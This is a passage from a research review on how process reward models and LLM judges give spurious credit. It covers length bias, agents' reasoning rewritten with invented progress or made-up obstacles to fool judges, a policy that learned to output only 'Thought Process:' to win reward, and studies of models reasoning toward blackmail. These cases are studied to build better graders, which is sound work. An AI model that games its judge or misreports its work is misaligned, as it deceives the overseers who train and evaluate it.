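Researchers knew about length bias before they looked for it in PRMs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores that a grader trained on human preferences gave to 4,000 whole answers, and reported a strong correlation between score and length. The correlation may arise partly because longer answers are better.

Zheng and colleagues, whose causal diagram of length appeared earlier, used edits to rule out that explanation for PRMs. They made two longer versions of each step in existing model-written solutions. In one, they repeated the step's text word for word. In the other, DeepSeek, a language model, rewrote the step at slightly greater length and was told to keep the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. Human checkers compared 300 of the expanded versions with their originals and passed 95.3% of them.

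The longer versions consistently received higher scores. Zheng and colleagues show this in plots of score against length, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the averages that Tiwari and colleagues report.

Their correction, CoLD, starts from a counterfactual. For a step $S$ with length $L$, the length bias is the difference between its actual score and the score it would get at another length $\tilde{L}$ with the same content:

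$$\text{Bias}(S) = r(S) - r(S_{L \leftarrow \tilde{L}})$$

Nobody can observe the second term exactly, because changing a step's length always changes its text in other ways. CoLD therefore combines three approximations.

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty proportional to the step's length. If $r$ is the step's original score and $\ell$ is its number of tokens, the corrected score is $r^* = r - \alpha\ell$, where the developer chooses $\alpha$.

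The second is a bias estimator, a small language model that estimates $b$, the part of the score that comes from length. The corrected score is $r^* = r - \lambda b$. Training pushes the correlation between $r^*$ and length towards zero, separately for correct and incorrect steps. This separation matters because very short steps may really be wrong more often, and the correction should not remove that difference. Another term in the training objective keeps $r^*$ useful for predicting correctness.

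The third approximation trains the PRM and the estimator together. The product $r\,\sigma(b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes $b$ into the range from 0 to 1, has to fit the correctness labels. Training also pushes the PRM's output to be uncorrelated with length and the estimator's output to be strongly correlated with it. The estimator receives a scrambled version of the text, which makes it harder to use the meaning. When the grader is in use, the corrected score is

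$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) = (r - c)\,\sigma(b)$$

This formula does more than subtract a length bonus. Zheng and colleagues found that $c = 1.1$ worked well across policies. Since $r$ is always below 1, this makes $r - c$ negative, so a longer step always scores lower if $b$ rises with length. But one policy did best with $c = 0.7$, and there a step with $r$ above 0.7 would score higher if it were longer. The joint version also penalizes any correlation between $r$ and length, including the part that exists because very short steps are more often wrong.

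To test CoLD, Zheng and colleagues gave the grader 16 solutions to each question, 8 originals and 8 lengthened versions, and kept the one whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows the results for a PRM they trained on human labels, before and after the full correction. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GSM-Plus grade-school ones.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | GSM-Plus length |
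|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8 → 49.2 | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 325 → 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 → 37.2 | 555 → 376 | 59.5 → 61.4 | 336 → 239 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 → 31.4 | 411 → 309 | 59.1 → 60.3 | 288 → 243 |

Accuracy rose in every case, and the selected solutions became much shorter. Stronger policies benefited too. With solutions from Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

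The shorter solutions are weaker evidence of better grading than they seem, because half of the pool was artificially long. A grader that always chose an original over its lengthened copy would reduce the average length without judging the mathematics any better. That preference would not improve accuracy, since both versions should have the same answer, so the accuracy gains need another explanation.

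Tests of the separate components suggest that shorter solutions explain only part of the accuracy gain. With Llama-3-70B's solutions to MATH500 problems, accuracy stayed at 44.8% with either the penalty or the estimator alone, but reached 48.0% with both. Joint training without the penalty raised it to 48.2%, even though the selected solutions were only 11% shorter than before. Most of the accuracy gain was therefore possible without most of the shortening, and joint training may have improved the PRM in ways unrelated to length. When Zheng and colleagues penalized length more heavily by raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 38.8%.

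When the correction was applied to EurusPRM, another open PRM, without retraining, it shortened the selected MetaMath solutions but lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus.

### Why the results on length conflict

Zheng and colleagues find that lengthening a solution raises its PRM score. Tiwari and colleagues find that adding or removing words changes most scores by less than 0.1, and they suggest that the PRMs they tested are largely free of the length bias of earlier graders. The two groups used different PRMs, measures and ways of lengthening a solution, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

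PRMs seem to differ in how they treat length. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) guided a search with two PRMs built on the same Llama base model, keeping the policy and search budget the same. One PRM led to solutions with nearly twice as many tokens as the other, and its training data had longer solutions and longer steps (an average of 58.4 tokens per step, compared with 46.6). They suggest that PRMs learn a length preference from their training data. This would explain why one PRM rewards length and another doesn't, but the two datasets came from different language models and so differed in other ways as well.

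It can't easily be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues also applied their correction to a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the same series as the one that barely reacted to added words. Their Qwen PRM selected solutions with an average length of 649 from MetaMath's solutions to MATH500 problems, compared with 381 for the Math-Shepherd PRM. The correction reduced the Qwen PRM's average to 338 and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.4%. These results suggest a length bias, but on MuggleMath's solutions to GSM-Plus problems, the Qwen PRM selected shorter solutions than the Math-Shepherd PRM did, 251 compared with 280. The same PRM may thus favour longer solutions on some kinds of problem and not on others.

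The kind of lengthening probably also matters. Tiwari and colleagues added words but did not repeat whole steps. Repeating a step doubles its length, while a wordier version may be only a little longer. If repetition produced most of the increase that Zheng and colleagues saw, both findings could be right. We can't tell from Zheng and colleagues' selection results, because they combine the two kinds of lengthening. A step that appears twice in a row is also unusual text, so a PRM's response to it may be poor evidence of how the PRM treats ordinary wordy steps.

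The tests by Tiwari and colleagues may have hidden a length bias because some scores had little room to rise. PRM scores run from 0 to 1, and changing the question's numbers lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85 on average, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the wording edits used the same originals, added words could have raised the average by at most 0.15. The plain-language summary of *Reward Under Attack* also describes the reworded solutions as correct, and a PRM would tend to score correct solutions highly anyway. This ceiling is less of a problem for Skywork, because its scores for the originals may have averaged as little as 0.45.

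Using the lowest step score as the solution's score could also hide a bias. If added words raise the score of every step except the lowest-scoring one, the solution's score stays the same. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring individual steps when they looked for the bias.

Tiwari and colleagues found no bonus for length, since added words lowered the average score with both PRMs. Even a bonus of 0.01 would be enough for a PRM to select a lengthened copy over the original solution. But if Skywork's score changes were normally distributed, only about 31% of solutions would have scored higher after lengthening, and the PRM would usually have selected the original.

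There is therefore good evidence of length bias in some PRMs for some kinds of lengthening, but not in PRMs generally. A better test would give the same repeated and reworded steps to both groups' PRMs, report the results for repetition and rewording separately, and start from steps whose scores have room to rise. Score changes below 0.1 would still deserve attention, because GRPO can turn them into large advantages.

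### From a changed score to spurious credit

Editing experiments give causal evidence about the grader. If lengthening a step raises its score, the score depends on length or on something that changed along with it. The extra credit is spurious only if the longer step doesn't also help the policy succeed, which none of these experiments tested. Extra words can't change the answer of a completed solution, but a policy partway through a problem conditions on its earlier steps and might do better after a fuller explanation. Testing this would require sampling continuations from both versions of the step and comparing how often they succeed.

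A PRM can also pass all the wording and logic tests and still credit useless steps. Suppose it gives a high score to the second test run in the leap-year example, keeps that score when someone rewords the step, and lowers it when someone falsifies the result. It responds correctly to both edits, but the second run did nothing to fix the bug.

A few chosen edits also don't reveal which weaknesses a policy will find, because researchers pick features they already suspect, while training reinforces whatever raises the reward. The Qwen PRM hardly reacted to rewording, yet a policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on its scores soon earned the maximum reward while solving no problems. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on the policies that learn from them, because policy learning is their main use and precise step labels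 are hard to obtain. An edit may also expose a weakness that never affects training because the policy never writes steps that exploit it.

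## Editing experiments on language-model judges

A model judge's input often includes the policy's own account of its work, such as an agent's comments on each click or test run. If the judge gives higher scores when that account is too favourable, the policy can raise its score by overstating what it did, without improving its work.

Researchers test whether model judges credit steps that do not cause success by changing the text and comparing judgments, as they do with PRMs. In most experiments, the judge gives one verdict on a whole run or answer, so the results show which kinds of text sway the judge but not which steps would receive the extra credit.

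### Rewriting an agent's account of its work

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports the most direct test on agents, which used 800 runs by web agents on tasks such as booking and shopping. Each step of a run consists of a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and the action it took. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in failed runs and left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether the agent had completed its task.

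This design isolates the effect of the written reasoning because the agent's actions and the run's outcome are the same in both versions. If the researchers had instead told the agent to write differently, it might also have clicked differently. The rewriting model could use only what the agent had seen up to each step, and it had to end each passage with the action the agent took.

| Rewrite | Change to the reasoning | Effect on false positives |
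|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A more assertive and capable tone | Up 5 to 10 percentage points |
| Careful reflection | A show of slow, methodical thought | Small |
| Invented progress | Claims of steps that never happened | Up 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V |
| Blaming the website | Made-up obstacles, such as slow loading | Up 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for o4-mini |
| Recasting the goal | A version of the task that fits what the agent did | Some clear failures judged successful |

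GPT-4o wrongly accepted 29% of failed runs when it saw their original reasoning, and about 56% when the reasoning was edited to include invented progress. With the original reasoning, o4-mini wrongly accepted only 6%, so an increase of 7.5 points more than doubled its rate.

The labels are a weakness of the experiment. GPT-5 labeled 500 runs as successes or failures, and the labels for the other 300 came from an existing benchmark. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 50 runs checked, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores on those runs imply that at least 46 shared one outcome, so at most four tested GPT-5 on the other. If some runs labeled as failures were successes, some of the new false positives were correct verdicts. However, wrong labels can't explain why the judges changed their verdicts.

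### Confidence, claimed progress and recast goals

Confident wording comes closest to a pure surface feature, because the rewriting instructions ruled out new facts. But one rewritten example adds the agent's claim that its search "establishes the correct search parameters", which changes the tone and also asserts something about the step's quality. Such claims may account for part of the 5 to 10 points.

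The reflective rewrites also reworded the reasoning, and their instructions asked for more detail, but they had little effect. The judges were therefore probably not just responding to longer or more polished text. It is mildly reassuring that the judges gave so little credit for appearing careful. But the rewrites added only words, so they can't show how a judge would treat an extra action such as a second test run.

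Invented progress is different because it changes the content, and the judge has the evidence to reject it. In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake when it read the original reasoning. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the website had confirmed March 30, the same judge accepted the run, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

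GPT-4o's trouble interpreting images only partly explains why invented progress misleads it. Invented progress raised its false positive rate by 27.3 points with screenshots and by 17.5 points with written captions instead.

Recasting the goal means replacing the user's request with something the agent has achieved. For example, a judge accepted extensive browsing as success even though the agent had not listed the cruise durations the user wanted. But step 1 of the leap-year run restates its goal accurately, and the experiment did not test whether accurate restatements earn extra credit.

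An agent can also produce confident wording itself. In one experiment, two web agents based on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 tasks. One had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other had instructions to sound confident and present problems as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but both judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

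Confidence probably accounts for only part of these gaps, because both judges also overrate ordinary runs. If 40% of an agent's runs succeeded, GPT-4o would judge about 54% successful, given its error rates on the 800 original runs. Comparing the two agents' judged success rates is fairer. The confident agent's rate was substantially higher, but 50 tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the instructions may also have changed the agents' actions.

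### Empty answers accepted as correct

Some judges make worse mistakes even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response's final answer matches the reference.

A collapsed training run revealed that a model judge could reward responses that contained no answer. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B judged its responses to supply the reward. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the policy's responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. This was a single run with one judge, but it shows that a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

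Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses to questions from five benchmarks. The responses included a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages, and every acceptance was a false positive. The table gives each judge's acceptance rate, as a percentage, for "Thought process:" on three of the benchmarks, followed by its average rate over all ten responses and five benchmarks. The verifier in the second-to-last row is a Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to compare answers.

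| Judge | Grade-school problems | MATH | AIME (olympiad level) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B verifier | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
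| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A judge that rejected these responses on one benchmark sometimes accepted them on another. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly all of them on grade-school problems but accepted a third on AIME, while o1 showed the opposite pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4 also accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems, so a preference for text that looks like reasoning can't fully explain the false positives. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. This could explain why false positives didn't change steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 models. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. False positives rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7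 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 to 72 billion.

Tests that removed the question from the prompt support this explanation, at least for mathematics. Without a question to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a benchmark of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so another cause must be involved there. Removing the question suits judges that compare final answers, but a judge of separate steps usually needs the question to tell whether a step is relevant.

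Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on a benchmark covering many subjects, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school problems.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it incorrect. They added these examples to the 160,000 ordinary ones used to train the existing verifier, and trained two new judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with people about as well as the existing verifier did.

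Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. Training on them had already reduced the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated answers helped most on general reasoning, where the older verifier still accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time and Master-RM-7B accepted it 2.0% of the time. The truncated answers also cover only how answers begin. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the cues that appear at the end of a solution, such as reflection and self-verification, which are closer to steps 5 and 6 of the leap-year run.

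### Length and restatements in single steps

The judges in these experiments gave verdicts on whole runs or final answers. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with human labellers on almost 595,000 individual steps. Their comparison is more relevant to step-level credit, although the steps were unedited.

GPT-5-mini showed no sign of favouring long steps. Its approval rate was about 30 percentage points lower than people's for steps of more than 200 characters, and 7 to 10 points lower for shorter steps. But only 3% of the steps were that long, and long steps tended to come late in a solution, where the judge was much stricter anyway. In the last fifth of a solution, it approved 59.9% of steps, while people approved 92.1%. Length itself may therefore have had little influence.

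The judge also treated restatements and checks differently depending on their position. The table shows its approval rate minus the human rate, in percentage points.

| Kind of step | First fifth of the solution | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | +9.7 | −43.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −30.2 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −34.4 |

The two positive figures are consistent with the judge giving spurious credit to early restatements and checks. Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted a step as approved by people only if it was marked positive, which required it to be correct and to make progress. GPT-5-mini may have approved early steps that were correct but made no progress. However, it was asked to rate whether steps were sound, so it may simply have been applying a different criterion from the human annotators.

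The categories are also unreliable. GPT-5-mini itself categorized the steps, and when GLM-5.2 recategorized a sample, it agreed on only 27% of the restatements and 12% of the verification steps. If the pattern is real, a policy trained on this judge would gain reward from early restatements and checks but not from late ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the judge may penalize late restatements for being repetitive.

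Studies of whole answers also find no uniform preference for length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers padded with filler to shorter versions. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions. When the longer answer was more complete, all the judges usually chose it.

### What newer judges get wrong

Most of the judges in the two main experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and later models might be harder to mislead. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model compared pairs of responses and listed its reasons, and another language model checked how many of the reasons given by human experts were on the list. Even the best judges listed only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

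Two judges could reach the same verdicts for different reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3-mini preferred the right response partly because a heading in that response described the advertisements as under 100 characters, while o3 found that the other response broke the limit. o3-mini accepted the heading's claim without checking it, the same kind of mistake made by the judges that accepted invented claims of progress. The heading happened to be correct, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the mistake.

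Judges may do well on ordinary data for the same reason. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative one. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than chance when it was wrong in half the cases. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% and 50%, close to these results. The confounded grader in the routine-check example similarly predicts well as long as the usual association holds.

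*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect faults in the work of research agents. The best overall scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning and 54.5% for faults in tool use. Several frontier models detected badly structured tool calls fairly easily but had more trouble detecting claims that the evidence didn't support. This fits the large effect of invented progress.

More information does not always help newer judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded tool calls, and their scores agreed less with a checking program's when the models could see the reference answer. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine frontier models reversed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts after simple pushback, and the changes usually made them less accurate. A policy in training doesn't normally argue with its judge, so this is only indirect evidence that assertive text in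 a trajectory would sway one.

### Warnings, rubrics and what they cost

The easiest defence is to warn the judge. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. With this warning, invented progress raised the false positive rates of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by about 3 percentage points instead of 7.5. The increase fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a small open model.

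They also had the judge list the key points the task required, then check the run against this rubric. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering a rubric's levels or relabeling its scores can shift the scores a judge gives, even though neither changes the rubric's meaning.

Asking for more verdicts also helped, but only partly. When GPT-4o gave 32 verdicts instead of 4 and the majority decided, the relative rise in false positives fell from roughly 23% to 15% for confident wording, but only from 93% to 84% for invented progress. Majority voting can remove random errors but can't do much about a mistake the judge makes most of the time.

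Defences such as strong warnings or removing the agent's reasoning reduced by up to 30% to 40% the share of correct failure verdicts that a rewrite could reverse, but they also lowered the share of successful runs that the judges recognized by 10 to 20 points. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed and all 60 failures include invented progress. A warning that lowers the false positive rate by 9 points, as one did for GPT-4o, prevents about five false successes. If it also lowers the share of successful runs that the judge recognizes by 15 points, the judge rejects six more of them. Whether the warning is worth using depends on which mistake does more harm in training.

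Judges perform much worse without the agent's reasoning because honest reasoning helps them interpret the actions. When it was removed, the share of successful runs that o4-mini recognized fell by about 13 percentage points, and precision improved little across the judges. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though its prompt said that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure.

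These results suggest that warnings make judges stricter without making them much better at telling success from failure. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told GPT-5-mini that it was too strict. Its accuracy on ordinary steps rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, but most of those steps were sound, so greater leniency was enough to produce the gain. On equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

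Checking claims against evidence is more promising than telling a judge to distrust them. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the final state of the software agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge. Where nobody has written such a program, a judge can run checks itself. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a finished run and tests them. This system was more accurate than the best ordinary model judge on 445 runs of command-line tasks. Both methods check whether the task was completed, so they would rightly accept the leap-year run but would not show how much credit its second test deserves.

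## Interventions on the steps: do credited steps and routine checks change the result?

The editing experiments don't show whether the edited steps helped the policy succeed, because the solutions were already finished. To measure a step's effect, an experimenter has to change the step and let the policy continue from there.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks methods for establishing what a step contributed to an agent's run by strength of evidence, with PRM scores in the weakest group. Tracing which pieces of information reached the final answer gives stronger evidence, and replaying the run with the step changed gives the strongest. Replay is also the hardest to do, because a transcript does not fully record the files, services and random choices that shaped the original run.

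### Steps that leave the model's answer unchanged

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the True-Thinking Score, which measures how much each reasoning step affects the model's answer. To test a step, they add small random offsets to its numbers, or delete the step if it has none. They then cut the reasoning off at that point, prompt the model for a final answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too.

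Let $y^*$ be the answer, $s$ the step and $C$ the steps before it, and let $s'$ and $C'$ be the altered versions. The score averages the sizes of two effects:

$$N = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$S = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

$N$ measures necessity: whether the model needs this step when the earlier ones are sound. $S$ measures sufficiency: whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier ones are faulty. A good check may have low necessity but should have high sufficiency. For example, if altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 after sound steps, but from 0.60 to 0.10 after faulty ones, the check's score is 0.255.

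Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means its two effects add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored that low, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were calculations, so a grader that looked only for restatements and routine checks would miss them.

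Some low-scoring steps were checks. In one solution, a model calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.14 inches, recalculates it more precisely as 4.1421, and rounds it to 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005. Models also sometimes failed to use a correct check when they needed it. After the researchers altered the earlier steps, the check still pointed to the right answer, but the model gave a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues recovered about 51% of these cases at best by adjusting the model's internal activations to make it use the check more. A grader that reads only the text cannot detect whether the model used a check.

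The researchers tested the scores by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and asking the model to answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The higher-scoring half is therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model may not have been able to write those steps without the deleted ones, since later steps often contain the results of earlier ones.

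A training test avoids that problem. The researchers removed half the steps from 300 solutions and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the result. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell by one third, from 732 tokens to 488, though the paper reports a cut of 66%. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 tokens to 279. The model could therefore skip a good deal of its usual reasoning, though not necessarily as much as the share of low-scoring steps suggests.

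### What the True-Thinking Score leaves out

The score measures a step's effect on the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A mistaken step can score high by leading the model to a wrong answer. A step can also score high by pushing the model away from its eventual answer, because the formula uses absolute values. A high score is therefore no reason to credit a step. A low score is more informative, because a step that never influences the answer can't make it right. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their scores with a grader's, so their experiment shows that steps with almost no effect are common, but it doesn't show that PRMs overrate them.

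Even low True-Thinking Scores can mislead, because the method forces the model to answer immediately instead of letting it continue. As *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains, if a model always writes some crucial step late in its reasoning, an answer forced before that step will usually be wrong whatever the earlier steps contain, so the earlier steps will appear unimportant. Later steps did tend to get higher scores, which fits this explanation, although they may also matter more. *Thought Anchors* avoids the problem by letting the model finish its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it.

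The alterations can also be too crude. In one example, the random offsets turn a correct trigonometric check into a series of false equations with arbitrary exponents, and the model's confidence in its answer hardly changes. The model may have ignored the line because it was obviously garbled, in which case the test gives little evidence about whether the original check affected the answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that unnatural edits can understate the effect of a reasoning step. They studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information, and inserted sentences into its reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average. They didn't fit what the model had been writing, and it often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning,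 sampled from the model itself at that point in its reasoning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely.

### Comparing credit with effect

Suppose a PRM gives a step 0.85. An experimenter runs the policy 50 times from just after the step and 50 times from the same point without it. With the step, 31 runs succeed, and without it, 30 do. The measured effect is $0.62 - 0.60 = 0.02$, and its standard error is

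$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.10$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to +0.21. The step could be quite harmful, useless or very helpful, so this result can't show that the credit is spurious. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 1,200 runs per arm. An effect of 0.02 would then be only one standard error from zero, and distinguishing it from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 4,800 runs per arm.

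If the PRM's score is meant to be the chance of success from that point, 0.85 is clearly too high, whether or not the step helped. The success rate in the same 50 runs was 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.07. If the score is instead the probability that the step is correct, 0.85 may be reasonable, and the mistake would be using it as step credit.

It's often more practical to measure the average effect of a type of step. With 200 restatements and 50 runs per arm for each, the sampling error of the average effect falls to about 0.7 percentage points. If the PRM gives restatements and code edits the same average score, but restatements have an average effect near zero and edits raise success by 15 percentage points, its scores don't reflect what the steps contribute. But testing the restatements takes 20,000 runs and doesn't identify which of them were useless.

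Correlating scores with measured effects step by step also makes a good grader look worse, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 across steps. With 50 runs per arm, the sampling error is about as large, so even scores that matched the true effects exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.72 with the measured effects.

A step can contribute to the result and still show no effect when it is deleted, because another step supplies the same information or the policy writes the deleted content again later. An experimenter who treats every zero effect as spurious credit will therefore sometimes fault a grader for rewarding a useful step.

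Content removed from a model's reasoning can reappear later, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until it stays absent. When they removed each sentence only once, different kinds of sentence seemed about equally important to whether the model resorted to blackmail. When they kept the content out, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect. These statements sound like a motive, so a judge that read the reasoning could easily give them too much weight.

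### Replaying an agent's run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies interventions to agents that use tools. The system records the exact state before each action. To test a step, it keeps the earlier actions, draws a new action from the same policy, and lets the agent continue many times. It then compares how often these runs end badly with the original outcome. Asking a model judge to find the responsible step instead is unreliable. The best accuracy was about 14% on a benchmark of agent failures that Shah cites.

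Redrawing an early action also redraws every later decision. An irrelevant first step can therefore seem to matter, because the agent sometimes avoids its real mistake in the new run. Shah's solution is to find the latest step where redrawing the action still makes a statistically clear difference. If a malicious message tricks a support agent into giving a refund, this should be the step where the agent decides to refund, before it calls the refund tool. In the leap-year run, it would probably be the correction in step 3. Comparing runs with and without a step, as in the example above, avoids this problem because both sets of runs redraw everything that follows.

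Some steps matter only in combination. For these, Shah uses the Shapley value, which adds steps in many orders and averages each step's contribution. In a synthetic run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the exact answer of 0.91.

Sharing credit in this way is less suitable for redundant checks. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time without running a test, and 80% of the time if it runs the test once or twice. When it runs the test twice, removing either run leaves the success rate at 80%, so each run seems useless. The Shapley value gives each run 10 percentage points, which credits testing for the improvement but also rewards the unnecessary second run. Measuring the gain from each step in the order the steps happened gives the first run 20 points and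 the second none. This method is the most useful of the three for training, because the policy decides whether to test again after the first result is available.

Shah checked the method's accuracy only on synthetic cases with known answers, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. An experimenter can restore a folder of code fairly easily, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

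### Whether writing tests helps coding agents

An intervention can also change a habit across whole runs, which takes less work than replaying single steps. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with four models on 500 real software issues. They told two models to write at least one new test file and told the other two, which nearly always wrote tests, not to write any.

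In two simple comparisons, more testing went with less success. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Across six models, runs that wrote tests executed them an average of 6.45 times on unsolved issues and 4.82 times on solved ones. Neither comparison shows that testing is useless, because the models differ in ability and hard issues probably call for more testing.

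Changing the instructions had little effect on the number of issues solved.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

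The clearest result is from GPT-5.2, which went from writing no tests to writing some on 93.2% of the issues. It still solved the same number overall, because 27 newly solved issues were offset by 27 that it no longer solved.

The evidence from stopping models from writing tests is less clear. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved fewer issues, and none of the intervals rules out a loss of a few percentage points. Together, the two models failed 113 issues they had solved before and solved 91 new ones. If the issues were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it failed 49 it had solved before and solved 28 new ones. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but DeepSeek's behaviour determined which issues were in this group, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

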